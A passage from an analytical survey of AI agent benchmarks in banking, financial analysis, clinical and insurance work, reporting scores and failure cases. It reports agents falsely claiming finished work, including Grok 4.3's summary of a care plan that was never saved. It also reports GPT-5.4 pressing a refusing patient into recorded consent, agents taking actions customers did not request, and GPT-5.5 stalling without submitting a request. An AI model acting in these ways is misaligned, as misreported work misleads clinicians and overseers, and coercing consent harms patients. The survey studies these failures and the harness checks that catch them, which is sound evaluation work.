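*Beyond pass@1* recommends splitting long tasks into short ones, and projects that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. The study didn't test splitting, and the projection leaves out the requirement that every part succeed. If a task had four independent parts, each with a 92.9% chance of success, the whole task would succeed only 74% of the time, less often than without splitting. Splitting helps if something checks each part and repeats the ones that failed, and in a clinic that check has to come before the agent sends the prescription.

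More reasoning before each answer helps with some of these problems. In *MedMT-Bench*, turning on reasoning mode raised scores for remembering and linking details from 42% to 56% for Qwen3 32B and from 34% to 45% for GLM-4.5, but neither model improved on the safety questions.

The harness can enforce some precautions without relying on the model. It can refetch Mr. Okafor's weight and creatinine right before any prescription, which would replace the stale result from nine o'clock. It can also keep its own list of open cases and reject an agent's report that the work is finished while any case remains open. None of these studies measured how much such checks would help, but the second check would have caught the marathon agents' false reports of completion.

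## Missed rules and wrong figures in financial work

In τ-bench, the agent's instructions contain the shop's or airline's whole policy. A bank's rules can fill hundreds of documents, and its agent has to search them for the few rules that apply to a customer's request. If it misses one, the conversation may still go smoothly, because the customer doesn't know the rule either.

### A bank with 698 documents

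*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated bank called Rho-Bank. Its benchmark, τ-Banking (also called τ³-Banking), has 97 tasks and 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens. Some documents describe products to customers, including fees and interest rates. Others are internal procedures, such as how to close an account or handle a dispute. An average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from about 19 documents, and the longest takes 33 calls.

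The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after finding them in the documents. For instance, the tool that permanently closes a debit card is called close_debit_card_4721, and no agent could guess the number. The agent has to find the procedure that names the tool, unlock the tool and then use it. If it never finds the procedure, the card stays open and the end-state check detects the omission.

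Shi and colleagues compared several ways for an agent to search documents. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the agent's query. Embedding search converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. In file search, the agent gets the documents as files and explores them with typed commands.

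The simulated customers follow branching instructions. One, for example, mentions finding a card in a jacket pocket, but only after the agent has frozen all three debit cards. Two annotators checked 194 conversations and found 4 in which the customer made a mistake that could have ruined the task, so the simulated customers' mistakes account for few of the failures.

### The lost wallet

One task resembles Dana's lost card but involves more cards and more rules. Shi and colleagues show a run with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The customer writes that they may have lost a wallet with two debit cards, one for a Bluest Account and one for a Light Green Account. The agent searches for the procedures and offers to freeze both cards, since the customer isn't sure the wallet is gone.

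The customer agrees and gives an email address, a date of birth and a phone number. Rho-Bank requires customers to give two of four details correctly (these three or a postal address), and a name is not enough. The agent finds the customer's record, logs the identity check, unlocks the tools it needs and freezes the cards. It also notices a credit card in the record and asks whether that was in the wallet too. The customer had forgotten about it. The agent searches again, this time for the credit card procedure, and orders a replacement.

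Then the customer gives up looking and asks for new debit cards. The agent now needs a rule it had no reason to look up earlier. For entry-level accounts such as Light Green, the bank requires a 48-hour wait between closing a card and ordering the next one. The agent explains this, and the customer decides to close both cards anyway. The agent checks the recent transactions on both accounts, unfreezes and closes the cards, and orders a replacement for the Bluest Account only. When that card arrives, the agent activates it.

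An agent that relied on its first search might have ordered both replacements at once. The transaction check is also easy to miss. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case in which the card's rules and the transaction history require the agent to cancel a card that the customer only asked to freeze. The printed conversation reads well, but the paper doesn't report whether the run passed, and a reader can't tell from the transcript alone.

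Other tasks depend on the order of the steps. In one, a customer called Jordan Chen wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. Rho-Bank doesn't open business accounts for anyone who has a closed account on record, so Jordan's first request would block the second. Closing the checking account would leave Jordan with an account only 12 days old, and the bank requires one at least 14 days old before it opens a new savings account. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts before it closes anything. Jordan's instructions are to object to this change of order until the agent explains it.

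### What the first results separated

When Shi and colleagues published the test in March 2026, GPT-5.2 had both the best pass@1, 25.5% with file search, and the best pass^4, 13.4% with embedding search. The researchers also varied which documents the model had. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting.

| Documents available to GPT-5.2 | pass@1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
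| None | 1.0% | – |
| All 698 in its instructions | 11.9% | – |
| Whatever it found with file search | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Only those the task requires | 32.7% | 18.6% |

The last condition gives the model every document it needs, so it tests whether the model can apply a rule without having to find it. Claude Opus 4.5 did best here, with a pass@1 of 39.7% and a pass^4 of 26.8%. It had solved 24.7% with file search, so better search could have added up to about 15 points. About 60% of its attempts failed even with all the documents.

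This separation is imperfect because supplying the right documents also gives the agent the names of the tools and spares it hundreds of irrelevant pages. Those pages seem to hurt performance. GPT-5.2 did less than half as well with the whole collection in its instructions as it did when it searched, so a bank can't solve the problem just by using a model with a large enough context window.

Agents that find more of the required documents do not always solve more tasks. With the same embedding search, Claude Opus 4.5 found 58% of the required documents and solved 19.6% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 found 45% and solved 24.7%.

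For some later models, search is the larger obstacle. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved 14.7% of the tasks when it searched with a small embedding model and 52.7% when it was given the right documents. They ran each task only once and used a different simulated customer, so the 52.7% isn't strictly comparable with Claude's 39.7%. But the 38-point gap is far larger than any that Shi and colleagues found.

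Shi and colleagues also had language models explain the failed runs, then grouped the explanations. About 23% of failures involved poor searching or an unjustified assumption. For instance, many agents assumed that a customer who asked which account had the highest referral bonus meant credit cards. In 14.5%, the agent misjudged how products work together, for example by recommending a savings account with an advertised bonus when another account paid more without one. About 5% came from doing things in the wrong order.

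In another 4%, the agent believed a false statement that it could have checked. One customer claimed that the bank had approved all their disputes, and many agents paid out the credits even though the system had just shown them that a dispute was still under review. These four groups cover less than half of the failures. A language model's explanation of a failed run can also be wrong.

Speed varied even more than accuracy. With file search, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same success rate, but GPT-5.2 took an average of 26 minutes per task, longer than most customers with a lost wallet would wait, while Claude Opus 4.5 took three.

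### Scores in late 2026

Scores have roughly doubled since March. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The leaderboard gives one score per model and does not report repeated success. Two other sources do report it, as pass^4, for different models. *τ-knowledge* (2026) is an update from Sierra, the test's developer. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) is a November study from Zep, which sells memory software for agents.

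| Model | Tested by | pass@1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Shi and colleagues | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Sierra | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis | 51.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Chalef and colleagues | 57.2% | 41% |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 40 of the 97 tasks (41%) in all four runs, 27 in only some runs and 30 in none. If it had solved every task with the same 57.2% probability, its pass^4 would have been only about 11%. So it is closer to the predictable agent described earlier than to the erratic one, though its results still varied between runs on more than a quarter of the tasks.

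The trend is hard to measure because the setups differ. Shi and colleagues gave the agent one search method at a time, Sierra offered three at once, and Chalef and colleagues used their own harness. Whether Artificial Analysis used the same setup as any of them is unconfirmed. Developers have also made more than 75 fixes to tasks in the airline, shop and banking domains, according to *tau3 bench*, EvalScope's guide to running the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixes to tasks that agents previously couldn't pass.

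Results also depend on a model's settings. In the Zep harness, GPT-6 Luna solved 13.1% of the tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and 38.9% at its highest. A bank that chose a model for its leaderboard score and then lowered the effort to save money could lose most of that performance.

According to Sierra, the strongest models write more precise queries and keep searching as the conversation changes, while weak ones search once at the start and rely on those results. GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than GPT-5.2 with fewer searches, about 9 per task compared with 19. Many models still fail by taking actions the customer didn't request, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needs a replacement card.

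### Notes and skill files

An agent that works out Rho-Bank's 48-hour rule in one session has to find it again in the next. Several studies have tried to save such discoveries in writing.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave the agent a searchable memory. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the software they tested. After failing a task, the agent was shown the correct sequence of actions and wrote a short rule for that situation. It then tried the same task again, for up to four attempts in total. Averaged over the four attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 39.7% of tasks with the memory and 24.8% without it. Mistral Large improved from 6.4% to 17.0% with the memory, or to 10.3% when it was told only whether it had succeeded.

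These gains came from repeating known tasks. By the time the agent reached the later tasks, its memory held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet on first attempts it did about as well as an agent without memory. It also didn't always retain what it had learned. After solving a task, Sonnet 5 failed the next attempt at it 17% of the time. The corrections in the experiment were always right and immediate, which a bank could rarely guarantee.

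Chalef and colleagues' software turned successful runs by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, into skill files, which are written procedures that another agent can look up and read. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the files. The files raised their scores by 5.2 to 15.5 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. The gain was 17.0 points on tasks that Opus had solved every time, 5.0 on those it had solved sometimes and 0.6 on those it had never solved. Some of the benefit probably came from the files naming hidden tools that the agents would otherwise have had to find.

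A bank receives many near-identical requests, so notes that help an agent with repeated tasks are useful. The agent still has to handle new kinds of requests without them. Rho-Bank's documents don't change during the test, but a real bank would have to correct its agents' notes whenever a rule changed.

General guidance helped less. Lim and colleagues gave five models three skill files about banking procedures, customer conversations and searching. Across all tests, the files turned 73 failures into successes and 71 successes into failures. When the models already had the right documents, the files fixed 36 failures and caused 49. With weak search, they fixed 37 and caused 22. Neither result is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them is. This fits the explanation that written guidance helps an agent that lacks information and can distract one that already has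 it.

In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 made changes before verifying the customer's identity in 41.7% of tasks, even with the right documents supplied. Skill files reduced this to 15.6%, but its success rate also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. A rule in the harness worked better. When Lim and colleagues blocked every change until the agent had logged an identity check, none of the 467 changes DeepSeek-v4-Pro attempted went through too early. Its success rate was 49.0%, compared with 46.2% without the block, a difference small enough to be chance. They tried the block on only one model, but it should work with others because it doesn't rely on the model to follow the rule.

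### Analysts' questions

Financial analysis takes many steps but often involves no conversation. The agent receives one question, works alone for minutes or hours, and submits one answer. No customer supplies missing facts or objects to mistakes along the way, so errors must come from the agent's own research and arithmetic.

The main test of this work, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), has 927 questions about public companies. Vals AI, a company that tests models, keeps 450 of the questions private and bases its leaderboard on them. The agent has up to two hours for each question and six tools, including searches of company filings and the web, a calculator and share price data. In one question, the agent must rank large US banks by how far their capital exceeds the legal minimum. In another, it must judge whether the fashion company Ralph Lauren could justify buying its struggling rival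 Capri under stated assumptions.

Three LLM judges score each answer on a list of checks. Some of the checks are dealbreakers, facts or figures without which the answer is useless. The main score is

0 if any dealbreaker fails, and otherwise Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the score on check i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a question has five equally weighted checks, one of them a dealbreaker. An answer that misses two of the others scores 60%, but one that misses only the dealbreaker scores zero. The strict score, which Vals AI calls All-Pass, gives credit only if every check passes.

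On the leaderboard of 9 June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash came first with a main score of 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.9%. Every model scored below 46% on the strict score, which was 11 to 13 points lower than the main score across the leaderboard. Vals AI runs each model three times but publishes the average, so the leaderboard doesn't show how often a model answers a question correctly in all three runs.

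The overall score conceals large differences between types of work.

| Type of question | Best model's score |
|---|---|
| Summarising filings, basic calculations, comparing results with forecasts | Over 70% |
| Changes in what companies disclose, share price reactions | Mid-60s |
| Adjusting reported profits, comparing company valuations | 45–50% |
| Prices paid in past takeovers, building financial models | At most 23% |

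An investment bank could use such an agent to summarise an earnings report if someone checked the summary, but the agent would usually fail to build the valuation for a takeover.

A low score doesn't always mean a bad answer. In one published example, an agent had to determine whether Centene, a US health insurer, owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates if they spend too little of their premium income on medical care, usually less than 80% or 85%. The agent reported that Centene spent 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, and so was closer to owing a rebate in 2020. It added that the company as a whole owed nothing, but some of its local plans paid rebates in both years.

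The answer scored 60, and would have scored zero on the strict score, because the checks required a plain statement that Centene owed no rebate in either year. The agent pointed out that insurers calculate these rebates by state and type of plan, so its answer may have been more accurate than the answer key. We don't know how many other answers lost marks this way, but this case is a reason not to treat every failure as a wrong figure.

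### Correct methods with wrong numbers

In τ-bench, agents often calculated charges and refunds incorrectly. Analysts' calculations are longer, and one wrong number early on affects everything that follows.

Vals AI compared two models on a discounted cash flow valuation, which estimates what a company is worth today from the cash it should produce in future. Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 steps and passed most of the checks. GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 steps, most of them single calculations. Its answer had a similar structure and its numbers were close to the expected ones, but not close enough to earn any credit on most checks.

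Such strictness may look pedantic, but small errors in this kind of calculation can grow. Analysts often estimate the value of all the cash a company will produce after the last year of their forecast as

V = C × (1 + g) / (r − g),

where C is the cash produced in that last year, g is the yearly growth expected afterwards and r is the discount rate, which converts future money into today's. With C at $100 million, g at 2% and r at 8%, the result is $1,700 million. If the agent uses 7.5% for r, the result is about $1,855 million. A half-point error in one input has raised the value by 9%, although the formula is correct and the agent has applied it properly.

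Vals AI's Excel Modeling Benchmark, from July 2026, tests agents on spreadsheets, where the same fault appears as sound formulas with wrong inputs. A manager who checks only the formulas would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, they would have to compare the inputs with the company's filings, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save. The harness could make this easier by requiring the agent to cite a source for every input, so the manager could at least check the most important ones.

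### Advice that breaks conduct rules

An answer can have every figure right and still break the conduct rules that govern how financial firms treat their customers. These rules may, for example, forbid an adviser to promise a return or to recommend a product without considering whether it suits the client.

FinGuard-Bench tests for such violations with 1,020 expert-labelled pairs of questions and answers. In 2.9% of the pairs, or about 30, a harmless question got a non-compliant answer. For example, a customer might ask how a fund has performed, and the agent might reply that the fund is certain to keep rising. A bank that screened only its customers' messages for signs of misuse would miss these cases, so it has to check the agent's answers as well. The 2.9% applies only to this dataset and doesn't predict how often a bank's own agent would break the rules.

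FinGuard-Bench tests single exchanges, while CNFinBench also scores how well models comply with rules over several turns. Some violations are visible only across a whole conversation. A client might mention in her first message that she needs her savings next spring to buy a flat. Five messages later she asks which account pays the most interest, and the agent correctly names one that locks the money in for three years. The last question and answer would look harmless on their own.

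## Wrong, skipped and unfinished steps in clinical and insurance work

An agent in a clinic can reach the right conclusion and still leave the patient untreated if it doesn't create the order or send the request. Two tests from May 2026 check these individual steps. *PhysicianBench* covers doctors' work, and *χ-Bench* covers insurance requests and patient support.

### From single orders to whole cases

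MedAgentBench, the 2025 Stanford test, has 300 mostly single-step tasks that clinicians wrote from ten templates. Liu and colleagues point out that it assesses the action an agent intends, without checking what ends up in the record. A good score shows that a model can use a record system's tools, but not that it would notice Mr. Okafor's aspirin and end the order. Kameron Black, who worked on both Stanford tests, says in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* that MedAgentBench convinced him AI won't replace doctors soon.

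The 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question and the specialist answers after reading the patient's record. The tasks span 21 specialties, and eleven physicians reviewed them.

Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, an average of 6.7 per task. A program searches the record for the orders and referrals the agent should have created. For some checkpoints, it also calculates a value from the record, such as a stroke risk score, and compares it with the one in the agent's note. An LLM judge grades the reasoning and the notes.

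An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. If it passed each one 89% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete about 46% of the tasks, which was GPT-5.5's score. An agent can therefore score low on whole tasks even with a fairly high success rate on individual steps.

### A patient with adrenal insufficiency

Liu and colleagues print in full one failed run with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. A 69-year-old woman writes to her clinic that she is tired, her blood pressure is unstable and her heart is racing. Her body makes too little of the hormone cortisol, and she takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it. The agent has to judge whether this dose is enough and write a plan.

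The plan depends on which form of the disease she has. In the primary form, the adrenal glands are damaged and usually also stop making aldosterone, a hormone that controls the body's salt balance. In the secondary form, the glands lack a signal from the brain but still make aldosterone. Fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone, helps in the primary form but is unnecessary in the secondary form and can raise blood pressure there.

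The table follows the six checkpoints listed on Liu and colleagues' project website.

| Stage | Required | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find the form of the disease, current dose, hormone levels and blood pressure | Retrieved the data but didn't carry the recorded diagnosis into its plan |
| Reasoning | Judge the current dose and identify the form | Chose the primary form, although she has the secondary one |
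| Reasoning | Propose a new dose | Raised hydrocortisone to 20 mg a day |
| Order | Create a cardiology referral | Mentioned a referral in the plan but created none |
| Reasoning | Plan for symptoms that don't improve | Listed further tests and a possible later referral |
| Note | Cover everything and avoid unsafe advice | Recommended fludrocortisone |

The agent passed two of the six. These were probably the new dose and the plan for persistent symptoms, because the paper finds an error in each of the four stages.

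The diagnosis code in the record didn't specify the form of adrenal insufficiency, so the agent searched the clinical notes. It found a note that the patient had the secondary form, which her doctors attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids. The agent called this note "very informative", but after more searches it concluded that she had the primary form, because her level of the hormone renin was high and her sodium was at the low end of normal. Her aldosterone level, in the same results, was not low, which also counts against the primary form.

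The agent had the correct diagnosis in its context window and overrode it. The run took 44 tool calls, so the agent didn't fail for lack of searching. It recommended fludrocortisone but did not prescribe it, so the doctor could still object. But its summary called the drug essential, and a busy doctor might not reread the notes to check.

### Where clinical tasks fail

The table shows results for 5 of the 12 models in *PhysicianBench*.

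| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42 |

GPT-5.5's published scores imply that it solved 28 tasks in all three runs, 34 in one or two, and 38 in none. So for about a third of the tasks, a hospital couldn't have predicted from one run whether the next would succeed.

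Liu and colleagues attribute part of GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 to closer reading of the patient record. In one case, Opus wrote that a patient was not taking an acid-reducing drug when the record listed one. GPT-5.5 also made more tool calls on the tasks where it did better. But Kimi-K2.6 made as many calls as GPT-5.5 and solved far fewer tasks, so making more calls isn't enough to match GPT-5.5's results.

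The researchers also sorted the failed checkpoints by stage.

| | Retrieval | Reasoning | Orders | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 43% | 19% | 28% |
| Average of 12 models | 12% | 50% | 19% | 18% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck. These figures are weak evidence for that, because they are shares of all failures, not failure rates. In the adrenal task, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning. If the other tasks have a similar mix, reasoning would account for about half of the failures even if agents failed every type of checkpoint at the same rate.

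In the closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both models rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion, so the adrenal case is not typical. More often they had the right idea but left out a dose, a follow-up test or a safety warning. When they failed to create an order, they had usually described the correct action in the note but never carried it out, as with Mr. Okafor's aspirin. A harness could catch many of these cases by comparing each action in the note with the orders in the record.

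### Insurance requests and calls to patients

In *PhysicianBench*, the agent gets one instruction and then works alone. Some tasks in *χ-Bench* also require it to talk to a patient or another doctor. *χ-Bench* has 75 cases, divided equally among requests for prior authorization, the insurer's review of those requests, and care management. Agents use 87 tools to work in 20 simulated applications and have a handbook of 1,290 documents with procedures, insurance policies and medical guidelines.

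In one prior authorization case, a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer needs a whole-body scan to see how far the disease has spread. The insurer requires four items. His doctor's note and an earlier scan are ready. The pathology report is in his record, but nobody has attached it to the request. The fourth item, a statement of how the scan would affect his treatment, doesn't exist. The agent has to attach the report, ask the doctor for the statement and submit the request again.

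A program checks the final status of the case, the required documents and whether the agent changed anything outside its case. An LLM judge then grades the reasoning. A run succeeds only if it passes both checks. Agents can't undo a submission or a handover to the next reviewer, so they have to catch mistakes first.

Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code did best of the 30 combinations of model and harness in the revised version of the study. It completed 28.0% of cases in a single attempt and 18.7% in all three attempts. With only 75 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the single-attempt rate is about 20% to 37%, so this combination's lead over the next few is uncertain. The overall rate also combines very different patterns of results.

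| Type of work | pass@1 | Solved at least once in three runs | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18.7% | 24% | 12% |
| Insurer's review | 41.3% | 44% | 40% |
| Care management | 24.0% | 48% | 4% |

On the insurer's side, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 10 of the 25 cases every time and almost never solved the others, so an insurer might be able to work out which cases to give it. In care management, it solved 12 cases at least once but only one every time, so its successes are little help in predicting which patients it could handle.

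One healthcare worker who had no part in building the test completed 13 of 15 cases. One person's results can't establish a human average, but they suggest that most of the tasks are feasible. In 17 of the 75 cases, however, every combination failed every run, which could mean that these cases are very hard or that their scoring is too strict.

Agents did worst when they needed to stop and get what was missing from a prior authorization request. Across all 30 combinations, they succeeded in 37.8% of runs in which the request was ready to submit, but in only 2.2% of those in which the doctor first had to supply more evidence and 1.6% of those in which an incomplete request had been returned, as in the lung cancer case.

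In the insurer's cases, the agent also did worst when information was missing. The paper's breakdown implies that it handled correctly about 31% of the requests it should have approved, 17% of those it should have denied, and 3% of those it should have put on hold for more information. An agent that can't recognise missing evidence will submit requests that the insurer sends back, or decide a patient's case on incomplete evidence.

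### Two agents on one case

A real prior authorization is complete only when the insurer has decided. Chen, Metelski and colleagues therefore ran 23 cases with one GPT-5.5 agent working for the clinic and another for the insurer. The clinic's agent succeeded in 30.4% of these cases when it worked alone, but no case succeeded when both agents had to do their part correctly.

Most cases stalled at the insurer. According to the paper, two requests never reached it, 18 never got a decision from its physician reviewer, and five failed the final grading. These counts add up to 25, so some cases probably appear twice. Five cases should have included a peer-to-peer review, which is a call between the clinic's doctor and the insurer's doctor. The agents requested none in those five, but held two in cases that didn't need one.

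A large drop was likely even if the agents worked together without problems. GPT-5.5 working alone succeeded in 32% of the insurer's cases. If the two agents' successes were independent, both would succeed in about 10% of cases, and 23 cases run once each would then produce no successes about one time in ten. The experiment shows that GPT-5.5 was far from able to run the whole process, but it is weaker evidence that working with another agent made either one perform worse.

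### When a longer handbook helps

Chen, Metelski and colleagues tested whether an agent fails because it has too little guidance or too much. They removed the operating procedures, the medical library or both from the handbook and reran GPT-5.5.

In the insurer's review, removing the procedures cut the success rate from 32.0% to 17.3%, while removing the medical library barely changed it. In prior authorization, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with both parts removed than with only one removed. With one part left, it kept checking the request and refused to submit when it was unsure, but with both removed it submitted anyway and the result passed the test. Care management scores stayed close to zero in every version, probably because those cases depend more on the conversation than on policy.

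The prior authorization result fits what Lim and colleagues found in the simulated bank, where extra guidance could distract an agent. But it doesn't show that a hospital should give its agent less guidance, because an agent that submits requests without consulting any policy may pass when a request happens to be complete, but will also submit incomplete ones.

On average, agents also opened 29% of the handbook policies that the correct solution relied on. The figure was 18.5% in runs that failed because the agent misread a policy, but 44% in runs that failed on clinical judgment. Making agents open the relevant policies would probably help more with misread policies than with poor clinical judgment.

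### Why 5,886 runs failed

The researchers assigned each of the 5,886 failed runs to one main category.

| Category | Share of failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% | The agent had the relevant facts but made the wrong medical or procedural judgment |
| Unfinished workflow | 23.3% | It never took a required action |
| Stuck or abstaining | 15.6% | It ran out of time, repeated itself, gave up or refused to act |
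| Misread policy | 13.2% | It misunderstood the wording of a rule |
| Tool errors | 10.7% | It called a tool incorrectly |
| Test software faults | 1.0% | The software around the agent crashed |
| Hallucination | 0.8% | It stated something that its input contradicted or didn't support |

One of the insurer's cases shows the difference between misreading a policy and poor clinical reasoning. A 52-year-old man needs an overnight sleep study. The policy requires, among other things, a score of at least 10 on a sleepiness scale, and he scored 14. An agent would misread the policy if it took 10 to be the maximum. It would make a clinical reasoning error if it understood the threshold but dismissed his score because it wrongly blamed his sleepiness on something else.

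Grok 4.3 left a request for shoulder surgery unfinished. It gathered the evidence and wrote the supporting letter, but saved the request form without any answers. The system listed 16 missing fields and marked the request as not ready. The agent had all the information it needed to fill them in, but ended by recommending next steps to the user.

Nearly half of the stuck or abstaining runs reached the 30-minute limit. Others ended because the agent refused to act, as when GPT-5.5 kept checking a prior authorization request without submitting it.

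Some tool errors were easy to fix. Kimi K2.6 left out the first part of a tool's name, and the error message listed the correct names. The agent tried to write its own program to reach the server instead of copying one of those names, and it used up its budget. Tool errors were concentrated in one harness, DeepAgents, where a single badly formed call could end the run. A harness more tolerant of errors would have let the agent try again.

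In one hallucination, Grok 4.3 wrote a summary stating that it had completed an assessment and care plan for Margaret Ellis, a 79-year-old with depression and a substance use disorder. The system had repeatedly rejected the agent's entries because the dates were in the wrong format, and had saved neither the assessment nor the plan. A nurse who relied on the summary would believe that Ms. Ellis had a care plan.

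The low share of hallucinations depends partly on a strict definition. The researchers rechecked 136 suspected hallucinations, kept 48 and moved the other 88 to the clinical reasoning category. A language model and keyword rules did much of the sorting, and each run got only one main category even if several things went wrong. The totals also include many weak combinations of model and harness, so a hospital using one of the best combinations would probably see a different mix of failures.

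### Patients who say no

In 337 of the failed runs, 5.7% of the total, the patient refused and the agent kept pressing until the patient agreed. The researchers count these runs under clinical reasoning, but they deserve separate attention because they appear successful, with the patient in the programme and consent on record.

One such patient is Arun Desai, who has kidney failure and diabetes. When the agent, GPT-5.4, called to offer him a support programme, he said that he was doing fine and that every programme added paperwork. The agent offered a smaller programme, then a different schedule, and kept asking until he said yes, then recorded that he had consented. Under the handbook, once the agent had clarified any facts, it should have treated his first clear refusal as final, closed the case and told him how to come back.

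In 15 of the 25 care management cases, the patient starts by refusing and has detailed instructions about what might change their mind. Leila Khalil, a 76-year-old with post-traumatic stress disorder, agrees only if the agent does five things, such as checking that she can talk privately and telling her she doesn't have to describe her trauma. If the agent starts a questionnaire too early or presses her to involve her daughter, she won't consent during that call.

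The 15 cases account for 1,350 runs. Pressured consent occurred in 337 runs, about a quarter of that total if all 337 involved these patients, as the category's definition implies. Only 4.4% of the runs passed.

That pass rate is hard to interpret because the scoring conflicts with the handbook. An agent passes only if the patient ends up agreeing without pressure. If the agent accepts the refusal and closes the case, as the handbook requires, it fails. Training an agent to raise this score could therefore make it worse at accepting a patient's refusal.

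In one of the successful runs, Ms. Coleman, who has heart failure and kidney disease, also began with a firm refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 assured her that it wouldn't contact her daughter and made no promises about benefits. She agreed to join, and then said she was taking her apixaban only every other day to save money. The conversation probably helped her, since skipping doses of a blood thinner raises the risk of a stroke. But under a strict reading of the handbook, the agent should have stopped after her refusal too, unless its assurances count as clarifying the facts.

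An end-state check can't distinguish Mr. Desai's consent from Ms. Coleman's because their records look the same. To tell them apart, a hospital would have to review the conversations, and it should count freely given consent, pressured consent and respected refusals separately.

### Newer models and better harnesses

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues' leaderboard still showed the 12 models from the original paper. In November, *InclusionMed* (2026) reported results for 22 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, on five medical tests that include *PhysicianBench* and *χ-Bench*. It combines the five scores into an equally weighted index.

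Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 48.9 on all five tests and about 55 on the four that cover clinicians' work, so it must have scored roughly 20% to 25% on the fifth, *χ-Bench*. That is no better than the 28.0% Claude Opus 4.6 scored in the original study, although differences in setup and the small number of cases prevent an exact comparison. Gemini 4 Argon must have scored somewhat higher than Opus 5.5 on *χ-Bench*, because its overall average was slightly higher and its average on clinicians' work was lower.

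The gap between knowing what to do and doing it also remains. In *InclusionMed*, GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth of the 22 models on tests of medical reasoning and twentieth on tests that required it to act. On *PhysicianBench*, the ten best models had a lower median score for planning and carrying out treatment than for assessment and diagnosis. Liu and colleagues had already found that treatment planning was the hardest type of task for most models.

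The harness can change the results considerably. In *χ-Bench*, Kimi K2.6 completed 3.1% of cases in the DeepAgents harness and 15.6% in Hermes. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 24.4% in Claude Code and 17.3% in OpenClaw. Switching harnesses could therefore change a hospital's completion rate as much as switching models.

In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) built a harness specifically for healthcare. It helps the agent find evidence in the record, keeps track of unfinished steps, checks that changes were saved and enforces limits on what the agent may do. They compared eight agents with and without it on three tests, *PhysicianBench*, *HealthAdminBench* and a set of tasks with medical images, keeping the model, tools and time allowed the same. In *HealthAdminBench*, agents do insurance paperwork by operating the screens of a record system, two insurers' websites and a fax system.

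The harness raised pass@3 in 19 of the 24 comparisons and subtask completion in 22, but a clinic would also need to know whether it raises pass^3.

*Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated emergency department, in six-hour shifts of 12 patients each. With a standard set of tools and instructions, the model scored 4.39 out of 5 for diagnosis but 2.94 for taking the critical actions. It left 19% of the patients it diagnosed correctly without treatment for their disease.

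The agent also became less thorough as the shift went on. In the first two hours, it discharged or admitted 16% of patients after ordering at most one treatment, compared with 57% in the last two hours. Yuan and colleagues added a reference library of treatments, instructions that another agent had revised after earlier shifts, and three helper agents for setting priorities, making diagnoses and completing treatment. With these additions and the same patients arriving in the same order, the share rose only from 10% to 12% over the shift.

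In one case, a patient had a dangerously fast heart rhythm. The original agent diagnosed it correctly and ordered a blood thinner and fluids, but nothing to slow the heart, and the patient got worse. With the additions, the treatment helper flagged the omission, and the main agent then ordered a drug to slow the heart and started apixaban to prevent a stroke.

On shifts not used to revise the instructions, the score for critical actions rose by 22%, while the score for diagnosis hardly changed. The gain in timeliness on those shifts was too small to rule out chance. Language models graded all the results. Each version of the agent worked each shift only once, so the study can't show how often it would repeat its success with the same patients.

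## Real patients, real customers and the staff who review the agent

In most of the tests described so far, a language model played the patient or customer. Real people leave out symptoms, misread replies and ignore good advice. They also notice mistakes, so a patient or staff member can sometimes stop the agent from getting a session wrong.

### A chatbot and 1,298 members of the public

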